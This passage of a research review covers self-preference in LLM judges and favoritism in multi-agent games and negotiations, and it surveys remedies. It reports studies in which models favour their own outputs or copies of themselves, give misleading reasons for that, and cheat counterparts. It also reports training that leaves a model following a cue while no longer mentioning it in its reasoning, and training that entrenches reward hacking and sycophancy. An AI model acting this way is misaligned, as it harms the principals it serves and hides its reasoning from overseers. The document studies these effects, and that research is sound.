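The baseline and the treatment also differ in more than the division into dimensions. According to the paper's method section, the baseline judge scores each answer separately, while the treatment takes a majority vote over five choices. The printed prompts don't match this description. In both, the judge sees the two answers together and replies with a single letter. The treatment prompt asks the judge to consider the five dimensions and then decide on overall quality, but it forbids any other output, so the reply doesn't contain five choices to count. Unlike the baseline prompt, it also says that the procedure reduces cognitive bias and makes the comparison more objective. Either the dimensions or the mention of bias could have produced the improvement. Testing a prompt that mentions bias without listing dimensions would help separate their effects.

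Pombal and colleagues found that on IFEval, self-preference was much weaker when judges checked answers against a list of criteria than when they compared two answers directly. But judges that gave one overall score to a single answer showed about as little self-preference, so the reduction may come from not seeing a rival answer. Checking one criterion at a time produced slightly more bias than checking all of them at once.

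Asking a judge to reason before it answers has not reliably reduced self-preference. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, step-by-step reasoning sometimes raised the bias slightly. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that reasoning helped once they controlled for poor judgment. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval.

### Disguising the author

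If a judge favors text it recognizes or finds familiar, a developer can change the text instead of the judge. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on reading comprehension. Models read a passage of about 4,200 words, chose one of four answers to a question, and gave a short reason. A judge then compared its own answer and reason with another model's. The researchers showed the judge every pair in both orders, discarded inconsistent verdicts, and kept only pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

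Before the comparison, another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. The table shows how often four of the judges then picked the correct answer when their own was wrong.

| Judge | Original text | Two words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% | 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% |

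The gains are small but consistent. Lower quality probably doesn't explain them, because human raters saw no difference between the two versions in 500 examples, and the judges reacted less to the same replacements in text they hadn't written. A drop in explicit self-recognition doesn't explain the gains well either, since Mistral Small improved the most although its self-recognition score barely changed, from 8.3% to 7.1%. The replacements may work by making the text less familiar to the judge, since even two unexpected words make a text less predictable to the model that wrote it.

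The replacements can also lower accuracy when the judge's own answer is correct. Across all pairs, accuracy rose for six of the nine judges and fell for three. It fell most, by 2.8%, for DeepSeek-V3, which showed strong self-preference when its own answer was wrong.

Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove the difference in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the rival answer. Self-preference rose, though they had expected it to fall further. They suggest that when both answers were in the same style, the judge chose the one it agreed with, which was usually its own.

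That kind of agreement can occur without favoritism, because a judge that misread the passage will prefer the wrong answer no matter who wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues tested for this by applying their substitution control to the same questions. The control lowered measured self-preference from 30.0% to −6.5% for Qwen2.5 7B, from 33.5% to −7.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 35.3% to +6.5% for Llama 4 Scout. Only Scout still favored its own answers. For the other two judges, improving reading comprehension would be the better remedy.

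Style does seem to matter for stronger judges. In another test, Mahbub and Feng paired the rival's correct choice with a reason written by the judge, and the judge's wrong choice with a reason written by the rival. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the correct choice, even though it contradicted their own earlier answer.

They also restyled code without changing what it did. When Llama 3.3 70B's own program was wrong and GPT-3.5's was right, restyling Llama's program raised the share of correct verdicts from 22.7% to 54.6%. Those percentages match 5 and 12 out of 22 cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Llama 3.1 70B improved against some rivals and stayed the same against others.

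Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a new style, either "attractive" or "humorous". They then measured the DBG score, the gap between a judge's verdicts and those of the gold judges. With the attractive style, the score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B base version. With the humorous style, it fell from 8.4 to 5.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 2.0 to 1.2 for the 72B version. The test used 500 prompts, so the changes in the two larger models could be due to chance.

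Even the large fall for Llama-3.1-8B may have happened because DeepSeek-V3 improved the weaker answers as it rewrote them, bringing the two answers closer in quality. A judge that picks at random has a DBG score of 20 points when its own answers should win 30% of the time, but only 7 points when they should win 43%. Chen and colleagues checked that the meaning of the answers had hardly changed, but rewriting can improve a text without changing its meaning.

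Neither approach suits tasks where the judge should also assess style. If a third model rewrites two advertisements before the judge compares them, the judge is partly assessing the third model's work.

### Warnings and second looks

Warning a judge about bias takes almost no effort, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. Barzdukas and colleagues reminded Llama 3.1 8B about self-preference, and this reversed none of its biased verdicts. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results with Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B.

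The experiment covered seven biases, with 500 comparisons for each. In the authority test, for example, the wrong answer has a citation to an invented study and the right answer has no citation. One remedy is to name the bias to the judge before it starts. The other is to have the judge give a verdict, check it for signs of the bias, and then decide again. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for two of the biases.

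| Judge | Bias | Standard prompt | Warning | Second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Authority | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Authority | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Authority | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |

Across the 21 combinations of model and bias, the warning improved results in 13 and made them slightly worse in seven, while the second look improved results in 20. The warning worked better on the false-authority test, where it corrected 62 of the 106 comparisons that Claude first got wrong and the second look corrected 28. In a typical failure, Claude identified the citation as fake but concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was still relevant to the question.

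Some of these gains may be overcorrection, as with the judges that Zhou and colleagues trained. In the authority, confidence and formatting tests, the attractive feature was always on the wrong answer, so a judge could score well by penalizing any answer that had it.

None of the seven biases is self-preference. In a control experiment, Yin and colleagues told Claude either that the verdict under review was its own or that it came from another model. Accuracy after the review differed by at most 0.8 points, so Claude did not defend a verdict merely because it was labeled as its own. No one has yet tested whether reviewing its verdict would stop a judge from favoring its own answers.

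Differences between the models probably explain part of the conflict with the earlier result. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and all three newer models can reason at length before answering. But size and age can't fully explain the conflict, since the instruction in the hiring experiment lowered Llama 3.3 70B's bias by 49 points and DeepSeek-V3's by only 12.

The type of bias also matters. A warning about citations identifies what to discount, but a judge warned about self-preference must first work out which text is its own. If the judge favors its own text only because the text reads smoothly, there may be nothing obvious to discount. Yin and colleagues make a related distinction to explain why their results differ from those of a 2024 paper in which Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and others argued that language models can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In Yin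 and colleagues' view, a biased judge already has the information it needs to judge fairly and only needs prompting to use it. If so, a second look should not help a judge that has misread a passage and treats its wrong answer as correct.

The studies also measured success differently. Barzdukas and colleagues counted reversals among "biased" verdicts that people had supported about half the time, so even a good warning might not have reversed many. A reminder that lowered Llama's probability of choosing its own summary from 0.95 to 0.70 would have reversed none. Yin and colleagues used questions with known answers, and Xu and colleagues counted choices over all 2,245 pairs, including close ones where a small effect could change the choice.

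Yin and colleagues also compared prompting with RBD-8B, a separate model that other researchers had fine-tuned to detect four of the seven biases and give the judge feedback. On the three biases RBD-8B had not been trained on, its feedback lowered accuracy in five of nine cases, while prompting the judges to recheck their own verdicts raised accuracy in all nine. Prompting against a new bias requires no new training data, but the developer has to know which bias to name. Claude's accuracy on the length test rose by 4.6 points when the prompt named the bias, but by only 0.8 points when Claude was told to look for "any systematic bias".

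For a judge that already undervalues its own work, a warning against self-preference could make matters worse, just as one-sided training could.

### Effects and costs compared

The effects in the table come from different tests and measures, so they don't show which remedy is strongest.

| Remedy | Measured effect | Added cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting identity labels (Chae and colleagues) | Ends a 0.43-point label effect on a seven-point scale | Almost none | Preference for familiar prose |
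| Instruction to ignore authorship (Xu and colleagues) | Bias fell by 12 to 49 points | One or two sentences in the prompt | Most of the bias in two of three judges |
| Vote with two small models (Xu and colleagues) | Bias fell by 43 to 56 points | Two cheap extra verdicts | Any shared taste; effect on accuracy unknown |
| Vote among five families (Pombal and colleagues) | Less self-preference, no loss of accuracy | Four extra verdicts | Errors and tastes the judges share |
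| Separate dimensions (Yang and colleagues) | Bias fell by 31.5% on average in four judges | A longer prompt | More than half of the average bias; undervaluing one's own work is untested |
| Replacing two words (Mahbub and Feng) | 3 to 7 points more correct verdicts when the judge's own answer was wrong, in four judges | One rewrite per comparison | Belief in one's own wrong answer |
| Rewriting both texts (Chen and colleagues) | DBG score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points at best | One rewrite per text | Preference for content |
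| Warning about a named bias (Yin and colleagues) | Better results in 13 of 21 cases | A few sentences in the prompt | Biases nobody has named; self-preference is untested |
| Second look (Yin and colleagues) | Better results in 20 of 21 cases | Two extra passes | Mistakes the judge can't recognize; self-preference is untested |

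## Game and negotiation experiments on how agents treat AIs and humans

A biased judge affects which text wins, while a biased agent can also hand over money, follow bad advice or accept a worse price. Favoritism here means treating one counterpart better than another because of who or what it is. An agent that treats two counterparts differently may be responding to their identity labels, writing style or behavior. Experimenters can test whether the label matters by changing it while keeping the counterpart the same.

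### False labels in group decisions

*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) placed 9 to 25 agents in games that the group wins or loses together. The agents came from up to five open-weight model families, including Gemma, GPT-OSS and Qwen.

In Leader Election, each agent votes for a leader in every round and sends its vote and a short message to two other agents of its choice. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. In Exclusion, the agents vote members out by two-thirds majority until the group is no larger than the smallest family was at the start. In a third game, the agents elect a leader while answering a difficult science question from GPQA-Diamond, and the leader's answer counts as the group's. No agent gains anything by supporting its own family.

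To test whether votes spread mainly within families, the researchers gave each pair of agents a link, which was stronger the more often one agent adopted a vote the other had just sent it. An algorithm then used these links to divide the agents into clusters. The table shows how closely the clusters matched the families in groups of 12 agents, with equal numbers from each family. The measure, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

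| Labels the agents saw | Clusters compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| True | True families | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| False | Families on the labels | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| False | True families | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.13 |

Without labels, the agents barely clustered by family. With false labels, they clustered mostly by their assigned families rather than their true ones. Color names had as strong an effect as family names. When the researchers shuffled tags such as "teal" and "coral" among the agents in Exclusion, the clusters matched the colors at 0.75 and the true families at −0.01.

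Familiar prose doesn't explain the clusters. The models found messages from their own family slightly more predictable with or without labels, but clusters formed only with labels. However, agents assigned a higher probability to another agent's vote when the two shared a label, even a false one.

Labels also made the groups worse at their tasks. In the cooperative games, groups with true labels used 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens on average, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%. On the science questions, success fell by about a tenth.

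It is less clear that the agents preferred their own model family. They had to agree on an arbitrary choice, and labels gave them a simple way to make it, such as "vote for a Gemma". An agent could follow that rule without preferring Gemma models. But if every agent had followed the same rule, labels should have sped up agreement, and they slowed it down. The games also can't show whether an agent would give anything up for its own family, because no agent had anything of its own to lose.

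### Giving up money for a model of the same family

*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), by researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship program, defines welfare regard as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm another for its own sake. The researchers measured behavior that looks like such concern, and they don't claim to know what caused it. They tested five models in seven settings. In three of these, including the two games described below, one agent can give up resources to help another.

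In the budget game, two agents run purchasing desks for the same department. The first has \$12,382 and a list of six items costing \$12,245. The second has no money and a list of eight items costing \$1,987. If the first agent transfers \$1,987, the second can buy everything on its list, but the first must give up at least one item, the cheapest being a set of desk chairs at \$1,875. The department then gets 13 of its 14 items instead of six. The second agent can't repay the favor. The instructions include how to transfer money and a warning that the giver will no longer have it for its own items, but no direction to share or compete.

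The computing game has the same structure. The first agent holds 48,000 units of capacity, exactly enough for its six batches of software tests. Transferring 12,000 units would clear the second agent's backlog but leave the first with enough for only four batches.

Each agent knew which model the other was. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.8 gave, in 20 sessions with each recipient.

| Recipient | Budget game | Computing game |
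|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 40% |
| Grok 4.3 | 5% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 35% | 25% |

The difference in the computing game, 75% against an average of 26% for the other recipients, is too large to plausibly be due to chance. The difference in the budget game is only borderline significant. But the recipients wrote their own requests, so Opus might simply have found the requests from other Opus agents more persuasive.

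Cassel and colleagues changed the recipient's label in 320 further sessions of the budget game. Opus gave money in 55.0% of sessions when the recipient was labeled Claude Opus 4.8 and in 20.6% when it was labeled GPT-5.5. The recipient's actual model made almost no difference, with Opus agents receiving money in 36.9% of sessions and GPT-5.5 agents in 38.8%. GPT-5.5 agents labeled Opus received money in 51.3% of sessions, compared with 15.0% for Opus agents labeled GPT-5.5. Recipients always saw their own true names, so they couldn't adapt their requests to a false label.

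At these rates and \$1,987 per transfer, a recipient received an average of about \$1,093 per session under the Opus label and \$410 under the GPT-5.5 label, a difference of about \$680 from the label alone.

Opus rarely gave this as its reason. It usually said that giving to agents labeled as Claude was efficient, and that it kept the money from others to focus on its own task. The sums were the same in both cases, so these reasons can't fully account for its choices. The researchers also obtained summaries of Opus's reasoning in a separate run of 40 sessions between Opus agents. In ten of them, Opus said the recipient's identity had influenced its decision, for example because copies of the same model had no reason to compete.

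The wording of the agent's role also had a large effect. In the computing game, Opus nearly always gave when the prompt made it responsible for allocating capacity among all the agents, but almost never when the prompt made it responsible for its own service. The gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 recipients was widest when the prompt included little about the role.

Across the seven settings, Opus showed regard for its own family in 48% of cases and for other families in 36%. The other models showed no common pattern. On average across all five models, agents gave to their own model in 13.5% of budget sessions and to other models in 11.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grok gave less often to Grok than to any other model, though Grok recipients also asked for help less often in the computing game.

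Gemini 3.1 Pro also showed more regard for its own family, mainly by offering comfort. In one setting, the model managed a subagent that a scripted code reviewer insulted. Gemini comforted Gemini subagents in 85% of sessions and GPT-5.5 subagents in 80%. Opus, GPT-5.5 and Kimi also comforted Gemini subagents at least as often as any others, so much of Gemini's apparent favoritism may come from how Gemini subagents express distress. The label-swapping test used only Opus as the giver, so it can't show whether this explanation holds for Gemini.

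An agent can also have a selfish reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. Suppose two agents each choose whether to cooperate. Both get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the counterpart makes the same choice as the agent with probability $p$, the agent can expect

$$3p \text{ points from cooperating and } p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 4p \text{ from defecting.}$$

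Cooperation yields more when $p$ exceeds $5/7$ (about 71%), and a value that high is plausible for two copies of one model. Decision theorists disagree about whether an agent should reason this way when its choice doesn't cause the other's. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Akash Kundu and others in which models cooperated more with counterparts described as similar to themselves. This reasoning could explain that result, but it fits the budget game poorly because the second agent had nothing to give back and no comparable choice.

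### How much conduct matters

Opus responded to a name even though it could read everything the other agent wrote. In Chen's experiments with arbitrary groups such as Blue and Gold, agents paid much more attention to what others had done.

The bare group label had the largest effect when agents split ten points between two others and could keep none for themselves. This was partly due to one sentence in the prompt telling agents that they would receive nothing either way. Without that sentence, the share of all-or-nothing splits fell from over half to a quarter. When agents could keep points, there were no all-or-nothing splits.

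Chen then wrote ten-round histories for the agents to read before deciding. The table shows how many more points, out of ten, an agent gave to the candidate from its own group than to the one from the other group. A negative number means it favored the outsider. Agents could keep points. The prompt hid the candidates' group labels when the agent chose, but the history still showed each candidate's group.

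| Model | Each group favored its own | Everyone shared equally | Own group favored the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | +6.0 | +1.2 | −5.0 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +8.2 | +1.2 | −8.1 | −5.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | +0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

The last column shows what happens when an individual's record conflicts with their group's habits. Both groups had favored their own members, but this insider had given the agent at most 2 points out of 10 each time, while the outsider had given it at least 8. Of the 15 OpenAI models tested, the 11 stronger ones favored the outsider and the four smallest favored the insider. When the prompt displayed the group labels, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o switched to slightly favoring the insider, so a label can still outweigh an individual's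 record in mid-sized models.

After watching each group favor its own members, most models also favored a newcomer who carried their own group's label, even though the newcomer had never done anything. Unusually, Claude Opus 5.5 readily copied generosity toward the other group but hardly copied favoritism toward its own.

In the smaller models, these effects depend on how the prompt is worded. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose reduced the effect of history on GPT-4.1 mini from 3.8 points to −0.1. In the nine stronger models, the effect of history persisted across all four wordings that Chen tried.

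The small effect of bare labels here is consistent with the large one in the budget game. "Blue" gives an agent no information about a counterpart, whereas the name of the agent's own model may suggest shared aims or a trustworthy partner. Chen also tested different models from those in the budget game, and none of the groups consisted of humans or of a particular model family.

### When the other side is human

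Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, compared arbitrary groups of agents with groups that the prompt described as human. They ran 64 agents on GPT-4o mini. In each trial, an agent chose one of 13 ways to divide points between two others and received none itself. In one version, option 7 gave both recipients 12 points, while option 1 gave the first recipient 18 and the second 6. When the recipients came from different groups, the first was always from the agent's own group, so a lower option number means more favoritism toward that group.

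When both groups consisted of agents, the average choice was 4.2. Option 4 gives 15 points to the agent's own side and 9 to the other. When the prompt said that everyone in the other group was human, the average was 6.7, close to the 6.9 when both recipients belonged to the same group. Favoritism also disappeared in the two other versions of the game.

Agents showed the strongest favoritism, with an average choice of 2.8, in a version where an unequal split also increased the total points. The middle option gave both recipients −2, for a total of −4, while option 1 gave them 19 and −14, for a total of 5. Some agents may have wanted the larger total and used group membership only to decide who should get more. This can't fully explain the favoritism, because agents also favored their own group, with an average choice of 4.7, when doing so reduced the total.

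Wang and colleagues argue that models have learned a norm of treating humans fairly but apply it only when they believe their counterpart is human. In support of this, favoritism returned when the researchers led agents to believe the supposed humans were simulated.

The experiment has serious limits as a test of AI-AI bias. It used one older model, and the agents gave up nothing by being generous. In Chen's experiments, the effect of a bare label on this model fell from 2.7 points to 1.5 when agents could keep points for themselves. More importantly, the agents' profiles described them as pupils at a boarding school. An agent playing a schoolchild may not regard other AI agents as its own kind, in which case there would be no AI-AI bias to observe.

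This result agrees with the experiment by Soffer and colleagues about how models treat humans. In both studies, calling outsiders human largely removed the penalty that outsiders otherwise suffered. Models in the Soffer experiment usually discounted outsiders. The rate at which they followed a wrong majority fell from 13.3% without labels to 6.9% for another model family and 4.2% for the other arbitrary group, but it did not fall significantly for humans. The two studies conflict at first sight because the models in the Soffer experiment adopted a wrong answer more often from a majority of AI assistants (17.4%) than from a majority of humans (11.8%).

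Studies disagree on whether AIs get a bonus. Soffer and colleagues found one and Wang and colleagues did not, but the first study measured whether models accept an answer and the second measured whether they give points. A model might rate AI assistants as better at exam questions without favoring them when it gives out points. Soffer and colleagues also note that models may assume unlabeled participants in a study are human, in which case adding the label "human" would change little.

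In another test, Soffer and colleagues added one participant who gave the correct answer. When the wrong majority came from the model's own group and the dissenter came from the other group, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, up from 16.7% without a dissenter. A dissenter from the majority's own group had almost no effect. These figures are averages across AI-human, model-family and arbitrary group labels, and the increase was smallest for AI-human labels.

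Asking the models to reason before answering removed most of these differences. They then followed a wrong majority 6.7% of the time when it had no label, 8.1% when it came from their own group and 5.6% when it came from the other group. Reasoning has not reliably reduced self-preference in judges, but here the questions had correct answers that a model could work out.

In a trust game, one player sends money, the amount grows, and the other player decides how much to return. Cassel and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chengxing Xie and others in which most agents sent less money to AIs than to humans in such games, the opposite of AI-AI bias. An agent can favor humans in this way and still prefer machine-written advertisements, as the models tested by Laurito and colleagues did, because those models responded to text without authorship labels.

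The table compares the five experiments that varied group or identity labels.

| Experiment | Counterparts compared | What favoritism cost the agent | Main influence found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Del Giudice and colleagues | Same or different model family | A slower group decision | Label, even when false |
| Soffer and colleagues | AI or human, model families, arbitrary groups | A wrong answer | Label |
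| Wang and colleagues | Arbitrary groups of agents, or agents and humans | Nothing | Label, and belief that it was true |
| Chen | Arbitrary groups | Points it could have kept | Observed conduct |
| Cassel and colleagues | Same or different model | Items it had to buy | Label, even when false |

Only two experiments required the agent to give up something of its own to be generous, and the two with human counterparts weren't among them. Opus's willingness to make that sacrifice for its own kind is therefore evidence that it favors its own model family, but doesn't show whether it would give up more to help an unrelated AI than to help a person. The trust games address that question more directly.

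### Favoritism and bargaining skill

When an agent does badly in a negotiation, it may have favored its counterpart, or it may bargain poorly. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) shows how much skill and style can matter. Six models played a game in which a seller values an item at 40 units and a buyer values it at 60. If they agree on a price $P$, the seller gains $P - 40$ and the buyer gains $60 - P$. Each model played 20 games in each role against every model, including itself.

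Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to earn more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did well as a seller but badly as a buyer, and GPT-4.1 mini did badly as both. These differences can arise without favoritism. A person represented by GPT-4.1 mini could lose money to a person represented by Gemini even if neither agent's behavior depended on the other's identity, and training against identity bias wouldn't help in that case.

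The opening offer was one reason for unequal results. In 100 games that each model played against itself, the correlation between the first offer and the final price was about 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. The seller always spoke first, so some of a buyer's apparent generosity could come from going second.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, provide some evidence against unconditional solidarity among AIs. In their markets, four GPT-5.1 agents acted as experts and offered treatments to four other GPT-5.1 agents, who acted as clients. A client gained 10 points if its problem was solved, but only the expert knew whether the client needed a treatment that cost 2 points to provide or one that cost 6. Although the instructions said that all the other players were AIs, experts with no special objective tried to cheat their clients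 when the rules allowed it, and kept doing so over 16 rounds. In one-round markets, telling experts to value equality or total welfare almost eliminated the cheating.

Prices were lower in these markets than in earlier experiments on people, and clients generally received more of the gains. This doesn't show that AI experts were being kind to AI clients, because both sides of the market had changed from humans to AIs, and competition between experts could have lowered prices without any kindness. To identify favoritism, an experimenter would have to keep the agents the same and tell some of them that their clients were human.

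The same principle gives a measure of favoritism in bargaining. For an agent $i$ facing an opponent $j$, let

$$F = \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff of } i \mid j \text{ labeled human}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{payoff of } i \mid j \text{ labeled AI}].$$

A positive $F$ means the agent gives up money when it believes it is dealing with an AI. Suppose a seller gets 54 units from a weak buyer and 48 from a strong one, both labeled human. The 6-unit difference is due to the buyers' skill. If the weak buyer pays only 51 when labeled as an AI, the seller has given up 3 units because of the label. As in the budget game, the buyer must not see the false label, or it may bargain differently too.

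Games between copies are a poor way to detect favoritism, because the buyer's and seller's gains in the price game always add up to 20 units. When a model plays both roles and reaches a deal, it gains an average of 10 units per role whether or not it favors itself. If the seller and buyer both make concessions because each recognizes a copy, the price may not change. Their favoritism would have to show up elsewhere, such as in faster agreement or fewer failed negotiations.

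## Whether training on evaluation tasks carries over to negotiation and trading

No published study appears to have trained a model to show less self-preference or AI-AI bias when judging text and then tested it as a negotiator, buyer or trader. Chen and colleagues list agent tasks among the settings where researchers still need to study self-preference. The available evidence is indirect and comes from training against other biases and from experiments that trained models on text, then tested them as agents.

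Training that reduces favoritism in a model acting as a judge could fail when the model acts as a buyer. The cue may differ, because judges usually compare unlabeled texts, while a buyer may see the seller's name and past record. The cause inside the model may differ too. If a judge favors familiar prose and a buyer favors its own group, training that makes familiar prose less attractive might not change how the buyer treats its group. A buyer also has money at stake, faces a counterpart that responds, and follows the instructions of a principal, the person or company it acts for. Gains may not carry over even between similar tests. St. Amand and colleagues found that GPT-OSS 20B's gains in recognizing its own text barely carried over to other formats.

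### What a half-treated buyer loses

Suppose an agent ranks offers by

$$U = v - p + s\,M + t\,A.$$

Here $v$ is what the product is worth to the principal and $p$ is its price. $M$ is 1 if the offer reads like model-written prose, $A$ is 1 if the seller is labeled as an AI, and each is 0 otherwise. The constants $s$ and $t$ are the two biases in dollars. The label needs its own term because it can influence agents when the prose does not, as it did in the groups that Del Giudice and colleagues studied.

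Shopping agents respond to price, but other things influence them too. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) reports more than 80,000 trials with 17 models, in which prices, ratings and persuasive nudges often moved the models' choices 3 to 10 times as much as people's. A researcher can express a bias in dollars by finding the price cut that offsets it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a suitable design, in which a buying agent chooses among eight products in 200 trials, another model rewrites one product's description, and the agent repeats the trials. Varying the price as well would give an estimate of $s$, although a rewrite meant to persuade may change more than style.

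Now let a human seller compete with an AI seller whose offer has both the prose and the label. Let $h$ be the amount by which the human offer is better for the principal, and let $B = s + t$. The agent picks the AI offer whenever $h < B$, so it makes a mistake when $h$ lies between 0 and $B$. If $h$ is equally likely to take any value from −\$20 to \$20, the average loss per purchase is

$$\int_0^B \frac{h}{40}\,dh = \frac{B^2}{80}.$$

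Say that $s$ is \$6 and $t$ is \$4, and that training on unlabeled texts lowers $s$ to \$1 without affecting $t$.

| | AI offer chosen, no labels | AI offer chosen, with labels | Average loss, with labels | Extra price an AI seller can charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65% | 75% | \$1.25 | \$10 |
| After training | 52.5% | 62.5% | \$0.31 | \$5 |
| No bias | 50% | 50% | \$0 | \$0 |

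With labels, the agent still loses an average of 31 cents per purchase, though a developer who tested it without labels would conclude that the bias was almost gone. The loss is much larger if AI sellers know about the bias and price accordingly. When a human seller asks \$50 for an equally good product, the AI seller can ask for almost \$55 and still win the sale. Over 1,000 such purchases, the principal would overpay by nearly \$5,000, half as much as with the untrained agent.

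The label term could also be negative. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sun and others in which people and model judges trusted identical content more when it was labeled as human-written. If $t$ is −\$4, the two biases partly cancel before training, and $B$ is \$2. The same training then moves $B$ to −\$3 and raises the average loss from 5 cents to 11 cents. The unlabeled test would show the same improvement as before, even though the agent had started turning down good offers from AI sellers.

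This model assumes that each bias is worth a fixed number of dollars. A bias might instead matter only when the offers are close. The game experiments give some support to both views. Favoritism toward arbitrary groups shrank when agents could keep points for themselves, but Claude Opus 4.8 gave away items it needed when the recipients were labeled as copies of itself.

### What consistency training carries over to

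The best evidence on transfer between biases comes from consistency training, in which a model learns to give the same answer with and without an irrelevant cue. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on questions in which a user suggested an answer. They picked the suggestion at random, so it was sometimes correct and the model could not gain by opposing it.

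They then tested the model on new question sets, with the trained cue and with eight others. For most cues, the table shows how much more often the model gave a wrong answer when the prompt pushed it toward that answer. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control model had the same amount of further training on its own answers, but without the cue.

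| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23% | 16% | 3% |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50% | 39% | 17% |
| Worked example with a wrong answer | 36% | 28% | 10% |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14% | 12% | 6% |
| Argument for a wrong answer | 67% | 72% | 59% |
| Order of two answers to judge | 51% | 48% | 49% |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43% | 38% | 27% |

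The effect of the trained cue fell by 86%, and the average effect of the other cues fell by 37%. About a third of that average reduction also appeared in the control model, so that part did not depend on the cue. When Chua and colleagues used only one phrasing of the suggestion, the average reduction for untrained cues was 20% instead of 37%. A developer who trains on authorship labels would therefore do well to phrase them in many ways.

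The training had no effect on bias from answer order, the only cue tested on a judging task, in which the model compared answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chua and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt contained no biasing words for the model to learn to ignore. An AI label puts such words in the prompt, but familiar prose does not, so training against labels seems more likely than training against style to carry over to a model acting as a buyer. The experiments on unseen judge biases also suggested this.

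A later paper, *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, reports that the same method gave GPT-OSS 20B no average improvement on untrained cues, although it helped Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-OSS got significantly worse on the only cue that involved several turns, a wrong answer planted in the model's own earlier reply. This matters for negotiation, where an agent has to reconsider positions it has already taken. The training also made both models less likely to mention the cue when they still followed it. A buyer trained this way might keep favoring AI sellers but stop showing it in its reasoning.

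The researchers' alternative rewards a model for how often it does something, not for repeating a particular answer. Let $p_x$ be the rate of some behavior under prompt $x$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the rate under a reference prompt. With $T = 1$ if a response shows the behavior and $T = 0$ if it doesn't, the reward is

$$r = -(p_x - p_{\text{ref}})(T - p_x).$$

For a buyer, the behavior could be accepting an offer. Suppose the agent accepts 40% of offers from sellers labeled AI and 30% of the same offers from sellers labeled human, with the human label as the reference. Accepting an AI-labeled offer then gets a reward of $-0.1 \times 0.6 = -0.06$, and declining one gets $+0.04$. If the acceptance rate for AI-labeled offers drops below 30%, the signs reverse, so the training corrects an overshoot. On exam questions, this method lowered GPT-OSS's average susceptibility to untrained cues and largely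 preserved its mentions of them. It needed 64 training questions, compared with at least 2,000 for the older method, but the model had to answer each version of each question 128 times. Nobody appears to have tried it on trades.

Consistency training can also strengthen a bias that is already present without the cue. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied seven methods to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The method that Chua and colleagues used lowered the rate of reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in a task, by an average of 48.5 points. But it raised the rate of sycophancy by 10 points, though this increase was not statistically significant. A version that matches internal activations raised sycophancy by 18.8 points, which was significant. The sycophantic models often flattered the user even when the prompt had no cue,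 so their own answers were bad training targets.

A buyer that prefers machine prose in unlabeled offers has the same problem. In their work on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Irpan and colleagues avoided it by keeping only examples in which the model behaved well without the jailbreak. A developer could similarly keep only trades in which the agent's choice between unlabeled offers gave the principal the higher surplus (value minus price).

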